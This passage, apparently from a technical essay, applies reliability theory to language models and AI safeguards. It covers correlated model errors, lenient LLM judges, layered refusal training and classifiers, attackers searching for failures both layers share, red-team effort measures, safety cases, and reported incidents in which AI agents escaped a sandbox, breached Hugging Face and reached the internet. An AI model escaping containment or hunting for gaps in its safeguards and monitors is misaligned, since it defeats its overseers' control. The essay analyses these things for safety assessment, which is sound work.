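*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analyses the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. The regression on the first dataset implies about 74% agreement on wrong answers for two models from different companies that are each one standard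 deviation above average in accuracy.

These percentages cover only questions that both models got wrong and leave out how often that happens, so they do not estimate pAB. Two models could fail independently and still agree whenever both fail, if each question has only one plausible wrong answer. The measure suits systems that compare two outputs, like the database middleware described earlier, because they cannot detect identical wrong answers. A 1-out-of-2 system fails whenever both channels fail, whether or not their wrong answers match.

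Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, defined a measure that corrects for accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The correction is needed because two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions by chance. A similarity of 0 means the models agree no more than their accuracy alone would produce, and the maximum is 1. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

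They also had models mark one another's answers without an answer key. A judge that makes the same mistake as the model it checks will accept the wrong answer. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One large Qwen model accepted 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

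### Whether better models fail together more

Results from 2026 on newer models are mostly consistent with the earlier ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses in 400 comparisons. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and the average correlation between their errors was 0.56. Five small models with publicly downloadable parameters were right 66% of the time, with a correlation of 0.20.

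A correlation ρ between the errors of two channels can be turned into a probability of common failure:

pAB = pA × pB + ρ × √(pA(1 − pA) × pB(1 − pB))

With an error rate of 8% and a correlation of 0.56, pAB is about 4.8%. The second judge would catch only about 40% of the first judge's mistakes, whereas an independent judge with the same error rate would catch 92%.

Choosing different companies made little difference. Hossain and colleagues tested six leading models in all, and the correlation was 0.42 between models from different providers and 0.40 between the three from Google. The correlation between a leading model and a small one was only 0.07. The averages allow a comparison between two possible partners for a leading model:

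| Partner | Partner's error rate | Both wrong | Judges disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading model from another provider | 11% | 5.3% | 11% |
| Small model | 34% | 4.8% | 35% |

The small model is wrong three times as often, yet the pair fails together slightly less often. With this pair, however, somebody has to settle about a third of all comparisons.

The cause of the high correlation remains unknown. Adjusting for how hard the small models found each comparison barely changed it. A common form of additional training does not explain it either, because it lowered the correlation among three small models from 0.17 to 0.15. On a second set of 300 comparisons, about safety, the three models from different companies were right only 71% of the time, and their errors still had a correlation of 0.60. The three Google models' errors had a correlation of only 0.32 on this set, close to the small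 models' 0.29. The trend with capability therefore appears in these data, but not uniformly.

High correlations can also result partly from the way error is measured. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. When an unlikely event happens, every forecaster who called it unlikely is wrong in the same direction, even if they reasoned separately. The comparison with human forecasters is therefore more informative than the 0.77 alone, provided the human studies used similar questions.

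For two channels, the error rates and the correlation determine pAB. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves that with three or more channels, pairwise correlations do not determine how often all of them fail. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.1%. Seventeen problems is a small number, and an error in the answer key would also make every model appear to fail. Even so, pairwise figures are not a reliable guide to how much adding a third and fourth model helps.

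### Programs written by language models

A channel written by a language model is ordinary software, so testers can compare failures as Knight and Leveson did. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models solve 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests and compared the rest. On ordinary inputs, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than they would if their failures were independent, rising to 72% on extreme inputs, such as the largest the problem allowed.

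They then took majority votes among three programs. Average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.90, which was 43% of the gain that independence would have given. When all three programs came from the same model, voting achieved only 27% of the possible gain. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts such a difference. Asking one model for several programs is like commissioning isolated teams that all work the same way, so every program has the same difficulty function. Changing the prompt made almost no difference.

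In this study, the stronger models' failures were less similar to those of the other models, the reverse of the multiple-choice results. Many of the weaker models made the same simple mistakes. On one problem, 254 programs were too slow on large inputs, 209 of them from four models. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, so the trend might reverse among those. The type of task may matter too, since a program can go wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. No combination of models did better than the best single model.

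Ron and colleagues repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents and traced most shared failures to one mistake. Two conditions in the specification involve the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is too large when the points form an obtuse triangle. The mistake appeared in Python, Rust and Pascal programs. In 146 pairs of programs written in different languages, both programs failed at least once. In 81 of these pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same tests, so the second language provided no protection.

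### Training data as a shared difficulty

Two companies that train their models without any contact may still use much of the same public text. If that text is wrong about a topic or hardly covers it, both models will probably do badly on demands about that topic. Such a demand is hard for both builders in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and keeping the teams apart does not make it easier.

Suppose 2% of demands concern such a topic, and each model fails on half of these and on 1% of all others. Even if the failures are independent on any given demand, the probability that both models fail is about 13 times the product of their pfds.

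*Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues that traces shared behaviour across model families to common training data, similar alignment methods, and distillation (training one model on another's outputs). Developers could therefore try to reduce common failures by choosing channels that share fewer of these. An assessor would still need measurements, because two models with no known connection can behave almost identically. Kim and colleagues found that one such pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong.

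### Using the earlier methods on trained channels

Joint testing carries over to machine-learned channels with the least change, because it does not depend on how the engineers built the channels. But the test demands must stay representative of those met in operation. The accidents a reactor may suffer change slowly, whereas traffic and users' questions change constantly. A neural network may also react to a change an engineer would think irrelevant, such as a new style of road marking.

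An assessor hardly needs a conservative bound at the error rates of current language models. If two judges are both wrong in about 5% of cases, 400 labelled comparisons are enough to estimate pAB to within about two percentage points. However, testers need to count comparisons rather than votes. Hossain and colleagues examined panels of 100 comparisons, with ten judges voting on each. In up to 28% of panels, treating the 1,000 votes as separate observations produced a significant result that disappeared when each comparison was counted once.

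There is little support here for believing that the channels are not worse than independent (NWTI). If two thirds of pairs fail together significantly more often than independence predicts, as in the study by Nogueira and colleagues, doubt about NWTI should start at about 0.66 or higher. For two channels with pfds of 10⁻³, the claimed pfd for the pair before joint tests is then about 6.6 × 10⁻⁴, barely better than one channel alone.

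Bounds from demand classes help only if each channel is the better one in some class. Engineers might sort driving scenes into day and night when a network's failures depend on road texture. Both classes would then contain the same mixture of easy and hard scenes, so the assessor would gain little from separating them. The classes would also give false reassurance if the system moved to another city, because reweighting day and night does not account for different roads.

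A claim of perfection can be reasonable for a simple checker, but nobody has good grounds to expect a large trained network to be free of dangerous failures. A checker can lose this advantage if its inputs come from such a network. For example, engineers may be able to prove that a monitor brakes whenever the distance to an obstacle falls below a limit. If the monitor gets that distance from a learned vision system, it will fail whenever the vision system overlooks the obstacle. The assessor then needs a pfd for the vision system and must ask whether the controller relies on the same system.

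Retraining a channel creates a new program, so the old test record no longer applies to it directly. Zhao and colleagues calculated what the record can still contribute. Suppose the old version of a vehicle has driven the 69 million miles without a death that its claim required, and the assessor has some confidence that the new version is no worse:

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
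|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | 19 million |
| 80% | 170 million |

With 80% confidence, the new version needs more driving than the old one did. The worst prior assigns the other 20% to a case where the old version is almost perfectly safe and the new one just misses the target, and the old version's record is no evidence against that case. An assessor who could justify 90% confidence that the new version meets its own engineering goal would do better to start again, which would take 69 million miles.

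If both channels of a system use the same underlying language model, a single update to that model can change both at once, leaving the assessor with no unchanged channel whose earlier test results still apply.

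## AI safeguards facing an adversary, 2004 to 2026

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is an average over demands that arise without regard to the system's faults. For example, the way a pipe bursts does not depend on which bursts both shutdown programs would mishandle. But someone who wants an AI assistant's help with a crime can keep rewording the request until a version gets past every safeguard.

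Two safeguards on an AI assistant can work like a 1-out-of-2 system. The developer trains the model to refuse harmful requests and adds a separate classifier that blocks harmful answers. The demand is a harmful request, including its exact wording and the conversation before it. Both safeguards fail on the same demand when the model answers and the classifier lets the answer through.

### One shared failure in a million

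In the earlier example, each program mishandled 1,000 of a million equally likely demands. Suppose that both programs mishandle exactly one demand in common. Then pAB is 10⁻⁶, the same as if the programs failed independently. An attacker who knows the shared demand still succeeds every time until someone repairs one of the programs. If that demand were a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, pAB would fall to about 10⁻⁹, but the attacker could send it just as easily.

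Security against an attacker depends on whether the overlap is empty and, if it isn't, how much effort it takes to find a demand in it. The table gives the average number of attempts an attacker needs when trying demands in random order without repeats. In the last column, the attacker has a copy of program A, has already found the 1,000 demands it fails on, and tries only those.

| Demands that both programs mishandle | pAB | Attempts, searching all demands | Attempts, searching A's failures |
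|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never succeeds | never succeeds |
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ | 500,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 10⁻⁵ | 91,000 | 91 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁴ | 9,900 | 10 |

Knowing program A makes the search a thousand times shorter, although pAB is the same.

### Probability when failures are deliberate

Many security engineers doubted that probability applies to deliberate attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, reply that "deliberate" describes how a breach comes about. The system's owner still does not know when the next successful attack will come, and the attacker does not know where the system is weak, and probability can express both kinds of ignorance. They suggest counting novel intrusions separately, because attackers may exploit a newly discovered hole intensively until someone closes it.

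They keep the covariance formula but replace demands with attacks. Their example is a pair of intrusion detection systems, programs that watch a network for hostile activity. They expect detectors to fail more often than diverse programs usually do, because every detection method has natural limits. But those limits are partly known, so a designer has a better chance of choosing two detectors with different weaknesses.

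They also keep the bound from demand classes, with types of attack as the classes. Suppose two detectors have these miss rates:

| Type of attack | Share of attacks | A misses | B misses | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 70% | 2% | 10% | 2% |
| Known exploits | 29% | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| New exploits | 1% | 60% | 40% | 40% |

The average of the last column, weighted by each attack type's share, gives an upper bound of 2.1% on the proportion of attacks that both detectors miss. But attackers control the shares, and if they all switch to new exploits, the bound becomes 40%. The safe figure is therefore the largest value in the last column, not the weighted average. Even this assumes that attackers choose only the type of attack, and someone who has found an exploit that both detectors miss will get through every time.

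Littlewood and Strigini give up on precise prediction. They expect past data to be of some use in predicting what large crowds of vandals will do, because forecasts of mass behaviour often succeed in other fields, such as elections, but they consider statistical extrapolation close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. They still think probability helps a designer compare two designs and helps other people check an expert's reasoning.

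How much a second safeguard helps also depends on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, each of which was meant to be able to keep the service going alone. If an attacker has to guess a separate password for each server, defeating all 13 takes about 13 times the effort of defeating one. If they all contain the same back door, defeating all 13 takes little more effort than defeating one. If corrupting one server can subvert the others, the attacker needs to defeat only the weakest, so adding servers makes the system easier to attack.

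### Effort in place of time

The idea of measuring security by the attacker's effort is older. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, objected that existing security ratings, such as those in the US government's "Orange Book", described the safeguards that developers had built in. A higher rating did not guarantee that a system would resist attack better in use. Reliability theory measures the time until a failure, but time is a poor measure here because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. They proposed measuring the effort until the next breach instead. If E is that effort, the security of the system is

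R(e) = P(E > e)

which is the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. Effort can include money, time, skill and experience. It also includes work done away from the system, such as practising on a copy, and even the size of a bribe.

For the blind search with one shared failure in a million demands, the probability R(e) of withstanding e attempts is 1 − e/1,000,000. The system therefore has a 90% chance of withstanding 100,000 attempts. That is not very secure if an attempt costs a fraction of a penny, but it may be secure enough if each one takes a day's work. To predict breaches per year, the owner would also need to know how much effort attackers will spend in a year, a question Littlewood and colleagues set aside.

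Littlewood and colleagues also had to give up the fixed operational profile, because attackers abandon methods that have failed and invent new ones that neither they nor the owner had thought of at the start. The chance of a breach per unit of effort falls over time if attackers try their most promising ideas first, but rises if they learn from each failure. These effects might roughly cancel out, but Littlewood and colleagues leave that question to experiments.

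The risk depends on whether attackers share what they learn, as well as on their total effort. In the million-demand example, one attacker who makes a million different attempts is certain to find the shared failure. A thousand attackers who each make 1,000 attempts are also certain to find it if they divide the demands among themselves, but if they work without communicating, there is a 37% chance that they all miss it.

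Littlewood and colleagues also ask whether R(e) must fall to zero as effort grows without limit. It need not, because there may be nothing to find. With attackers, an assessor's probability that the overlap is empty plays the role of a probability of perfection. If it is 99%, R(e) never falls below 0.99 for that assessor, provided attackers cannot create a new weakness.

Several researchers then tried to collect data. Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues reported a pilot experiment in *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (1993). Their 1995 chapter, *Towards operational measures of computer security*, describes two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and reward. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche calculated how difficult it would be for an attacker to exploit the vulnerabilities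 in a model of a large real system. Such a calculation can include only the vulnerabilities already in the model, so, like a list of known shared faults, it leaves out the unknown ones.

### The earlier methods under a chosen demand

A pair of programs with one shared failure in a million demands has a 95% chance of passing the 46,000 random tests that support a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻⁴. The claim is correct for ordinary use, since the actual pfd is 10⁻⁶, but passing the tests gives almost no indication of whether an attacker could find a shared failure. Adding up the results of separate tests of the two channels has the same limitation.

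The developer can instead count attackers. Suppose it pays a red team of 460 people to look for ways past the safeguards. Each works separately for a month, and all fail. If they are a fair sample of the real attackers, the developer can be 99% confident that at most 1% of such attackers would succeed in a month. Each member counts as one test, however many requests they send. Among 10,000 real attackers, 1% would still be 100 people, any of whom could publish their method.

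Even an assessor who is certain that the channels are not worse than independent (NWTI) cannot claim anything against an attacker who sends only a demand on which both channels fail. When the two programs share one failure, pAB equals pA times pB, so NWTI is true, yet this attacker always succeeds. NWTI remains true if the assessor recalculates the probabilities for this attacker, because pA, pB and pAB are then all 1.

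Counts of shared faults, such as those for operating systems, are easier to interpret in one respect when there is an attacker, who can trigger a rare fault as often as a common one. In the earlier example, product C was a 20 times better partner for A than B was in ordinary use, because C shared only rare faults with A. But C shared five faults with A and B shared one, so an attacker has more ways to defeat the pair with C. The counts still omit shared faults that nobody has found.

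A channel's claimed failure probability is more likely to hold under attack if the channel fails only through random breakage. In the six-class reactor example, an attacker who could make the software fail at will, but could not damage the hardware or tell when it was broken, would still have to wait for the hardware channel to break. The bound would then rise from 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.009, the hardware pfd in the worst class. Random checks have a similar advantage. If staff review a randomly chosen one in ten requests before the assistant answers, an attacker cannot change the chance of review by rewording a request. The attacker can still try again, and the reviewer may not recognise the request as harmful.

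### What remains of the product bound

For a channel B that may be perfect, Littlewood and Rushby's bound on the system's probability of failure was pA × pnp. Their proof relied on a demand that arises without regard to B's faults. If an attacker chooses the demand, the argument changes as follows:

1. The system still fails only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. The attacker may have studied both channels, so the probability that A fails on the chosen demand is no longer pA. It can be anything up to 1.
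3. If the attacker can make A fail at will, only B's perfection can prevent a system failure, and therefore

probability that the attacker ever succeeds ≤ pnp

With a pA of 10⁻³ and a pnp of 0.01, the bound rises from 10⁻⁵ to 0.01. The old bound applies to a single random demand, while the new one covers any number of attempts. If B is perfect, every attack fails. A channel with a pfd of 0.01 doesn't guarantee this, because an attacker can search for the 1% of demands on which it fails.

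Channel A can still contribute if some attackers are unable to defeat it. If only one attacker in ten can defeat A, and the chance that B is imperfect is 0.01, then a randomly chosen attacker succeeds with probability at most 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. This assumes that whether an attacker can defeat A is independent of whether B is imperfect. Once one attacker publishes a way past A, the others can use it, and the bound rises to 0.01.

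The weaker claim of quasi-perfection is not enough against an attacker, because it allows a tiny probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the attacker needs only one demand that the channel mishandles.

The bound also depends on a well-specified critical property. Engineers can state and prove a property such as "the reactor shuts down before the fuel overheats", and "no data pass from this computer to the internet" is nearly as definite. But nobody can define exactly what counts as a harmful answer from an AI assistant, so nobody can prove a classifier perfect. Without such a proof, an assessor has little reason to put the classifier's pnp much below 1, and a pnp near 1 makes the bound useless.

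Even when the property is exact, the claim has to cover everything the attacker can reach. Littlewood and colleagues counted bribery and faults planted during development as attacks. A proof of the finished program does not cover an attacker who can replace the program, change its inputs or bypass it. In September 2026, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, a model in training exploited a misconfiguration in DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, and reached the live internet. A claim that the barrier between the model and the internet was perfect would have had to cover the barrier's configuration as well as its design.

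### How AI safety cases argue from layers

AI developers often describe their safeguards as "defence in depth", meaning several layers of protection, any one of which may be enough. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, illustrate the appeal with ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰, but if they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as for one technique.

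A modest common cause of failure is enough to remove most of the benefit of combining techniques. Suppose there are ten techniques and a 5% chance that AI capabilities suddenly jump, in which case each technique has a 50% chance of failing. Without a jump, each fails less often, so its overall probability of failure is still 0.1. Even if the techniques fail independently of one another in each case, the probability that all ten fail is about 5 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 500,000 times the 10⁻¹⁰ it would be if their failures were independent overall.

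Dung and Mai examine seven techniques for making a model safe, most of them ways of training it. These include learning from human ratings and having two models debate in front of a human judge. They look for conditions that could make several techniques fail, such as a sudden jump in capabilities, or developers who may be unwilling to adopt safety measures that make their models less useful. They tentatively conclude that the techniques share many such conditions, though with notable variation. Their analysis is theoretical and does not estimate the probability that the techniques fail together, so it cannot support a numerical reliability claim for the techniques combined. It does support their advice to put research effort into techniques that fail in different conditions, even if those techniques are individually less reliable.

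They leave out monitoring and other controls on a finished model, but regard these controls as promising additional layers because they work so differently. Monitors may still share weaknesses with the models they watch, since language models' errors are often correlated.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, distinguishes two kinds of safety case for misuse. In the first, the developer argues that the model lacks the ability to cause the harm. In the second, the developer accepts that the model has the ability and relies on safeguards.

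*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) works out the second kind in detail for an imaginary developer. The safeguards include refusal training, classifiers on requests and answers, identity checks, account bans, and daily retraining against newly discovered attacks. A red team attacks most of the safeguards together and records how long it takes to get useful answers to a set of harmful requests. Clymer and colleagues use this measure of effort, much as Littlewood and colleagues proposed in 1993, instead of giving each layer a failure probability and multiplying.

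Bans would keep interrupting the red team, so the developer tests the effect of bans separately. The main red team keeps its accounts but learns when it would have lost one. A second team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and the developer adds that time to the main team's time for every ban. If the main team needs 40 hours and would have lost five accounts, and a new account takes six hours, the total is 70 hours.

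Adding times is safer than multiplying probabilities, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the times are related. But dependence still affects how many attackers get through quickly. Suppose half of attackers need 10 hours to get past the classifiers and the other half need 90, and the same is true of replacing accounts. If the two skills are unrelated, 25% of attackers finish in 20 hours, compared with 50% if the same people are good at both. The average total is 100 hours either way. Testing each barrier with a separate red team would not show whether the skills are related.

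The developer then converts effort into risk. Suppose someone needs 100 answers and, without safeguards, would make five requests a day for 20 days. If the safeguards add 60 days, this person's chance of causing the harm after 80 days is the same as it would be after 20 days without them. The model averages this chance over how long people are willing to keep trying, multiplies by the number of attempts per year and the damage from a success, and subtracts the risk that would exist without the assistant.

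The argument covers only novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, and it assumes that the red team is more skilled than they are. It also requires the developer to keep testing after release and to correct any dangerous weakness within a month. In a simulation with example values, a month was fast enough because the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after someone released a method that defeated every safeguard. A month would be too slow if a few answers were enough to cause serious harm in days. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their calculation as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

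The attacker can also be the model itself. In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI escaped a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run with reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult.

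The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists three parts to OpenAI's guidelines: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. Developers would repeatedly have versions of the model in training attack its sandbox, and a live monitor could pause a run automatically. A failed escape attempt provides evidence about how a barrier performs under demands chosen to defeat it, which random tests do not. A weak attempt provides only weak evidence, and a later version of the model may escape even if an earlier one did not.

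In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described four layers of protection: the model's own alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block actions, and monitoring. At each stage of development and release, the company assesses "whether the combined protections are sufficient". This wording resembles ONR's request that the EPR's designers justify the figures for three protection systems in combination. But each EPR system had a stated reliability claim, so it was possible to see how much the combined figure depended on the systems not failing together.

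OpenAI has some evidence of how its monitors perform together. Business Today reports that the company ran its new monitoring on recorded activity from the July incident. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had left the sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This tested the monitoring as a whole, but only on one known incident, and the agents in the recording were not trying to avoid monitors that did not yet exist. The September escape is better evidence because it was a new event. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In both cases the monitoring detected the escape only after it had happened, so it could only help prevent later harm.

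### How far figures from ordinary use carry over

Some demands on an AI safeguard are not attacks. A user may ask a dangerous question without meaning any harm, or an agent may delete the wrong files by mistake. Littlewood and colleagues say that reliability theory's methods can deal with accidental breaches, and joint tests on recorded traffic would suit these cases as long as the traffic stays much the same.

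A large crowd of casual attackers may also be fairly predictable. Littlewood and colleagues think that if most attackers spend little effort and arrive one after another, the owner might reasonably assume that breaches occur at a steady rate per unit of effort. An assistant with millions of users could provide enough data to check this assumption. The developer would have to count each new attack method once, however often people then use it.

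Limits on the number of requests help because they keep each search short. With one shared failure in a million demands, someone who gets only 100 blind attempts has a 0.01% chance of finding it. Detecting repeated attempts helps further. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability s, and each failure leads to a ban with probability c. The chance of succeeding before a ban is

s / (s + (1 − s) × c)

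If s is 1% and c is 20%, the attacker's overall chance of success is 4.8%, whereas without bans the attacker would eventually succeed. A shutdown system has no equivalent of a ban, because it cannot stop the plant from producing another demand.

These calculations are for an attacker with one account and no help. With ten accounts, the 4.8% chance rises to 39%. If 10,000 people each make 100 blind attempts, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them finds the shared failure. That person can publish it, and everyone else then needs only one attempt, so limiting requests or banning users for repeated failures will not stop them. An attacker with a copy of a similar model can do most of the searching on that copy, where the developer cannot see the failed attempts.

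Stable past traffic is also weak evidence about future attackers, because attackers respond to the safeguards. When the developer blocks one method, people move to another, so each improvement changes the profile that the earlier figures described. If the attacker is an AI model, thousands of its copies may all try the same approach, which makes them more like one persistent attacker than many independent ones. A retrained version may search for weaknesses in a way that none of the earlier records cover.

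A developer could therefore use a measured breach rate to plan for casual misuse, such as deciding how many staff it needs to review alerts and repair weaknesses. The rate would be very little help in judging the risk from one well-funded group that prepares in private and needs to succeed only once.
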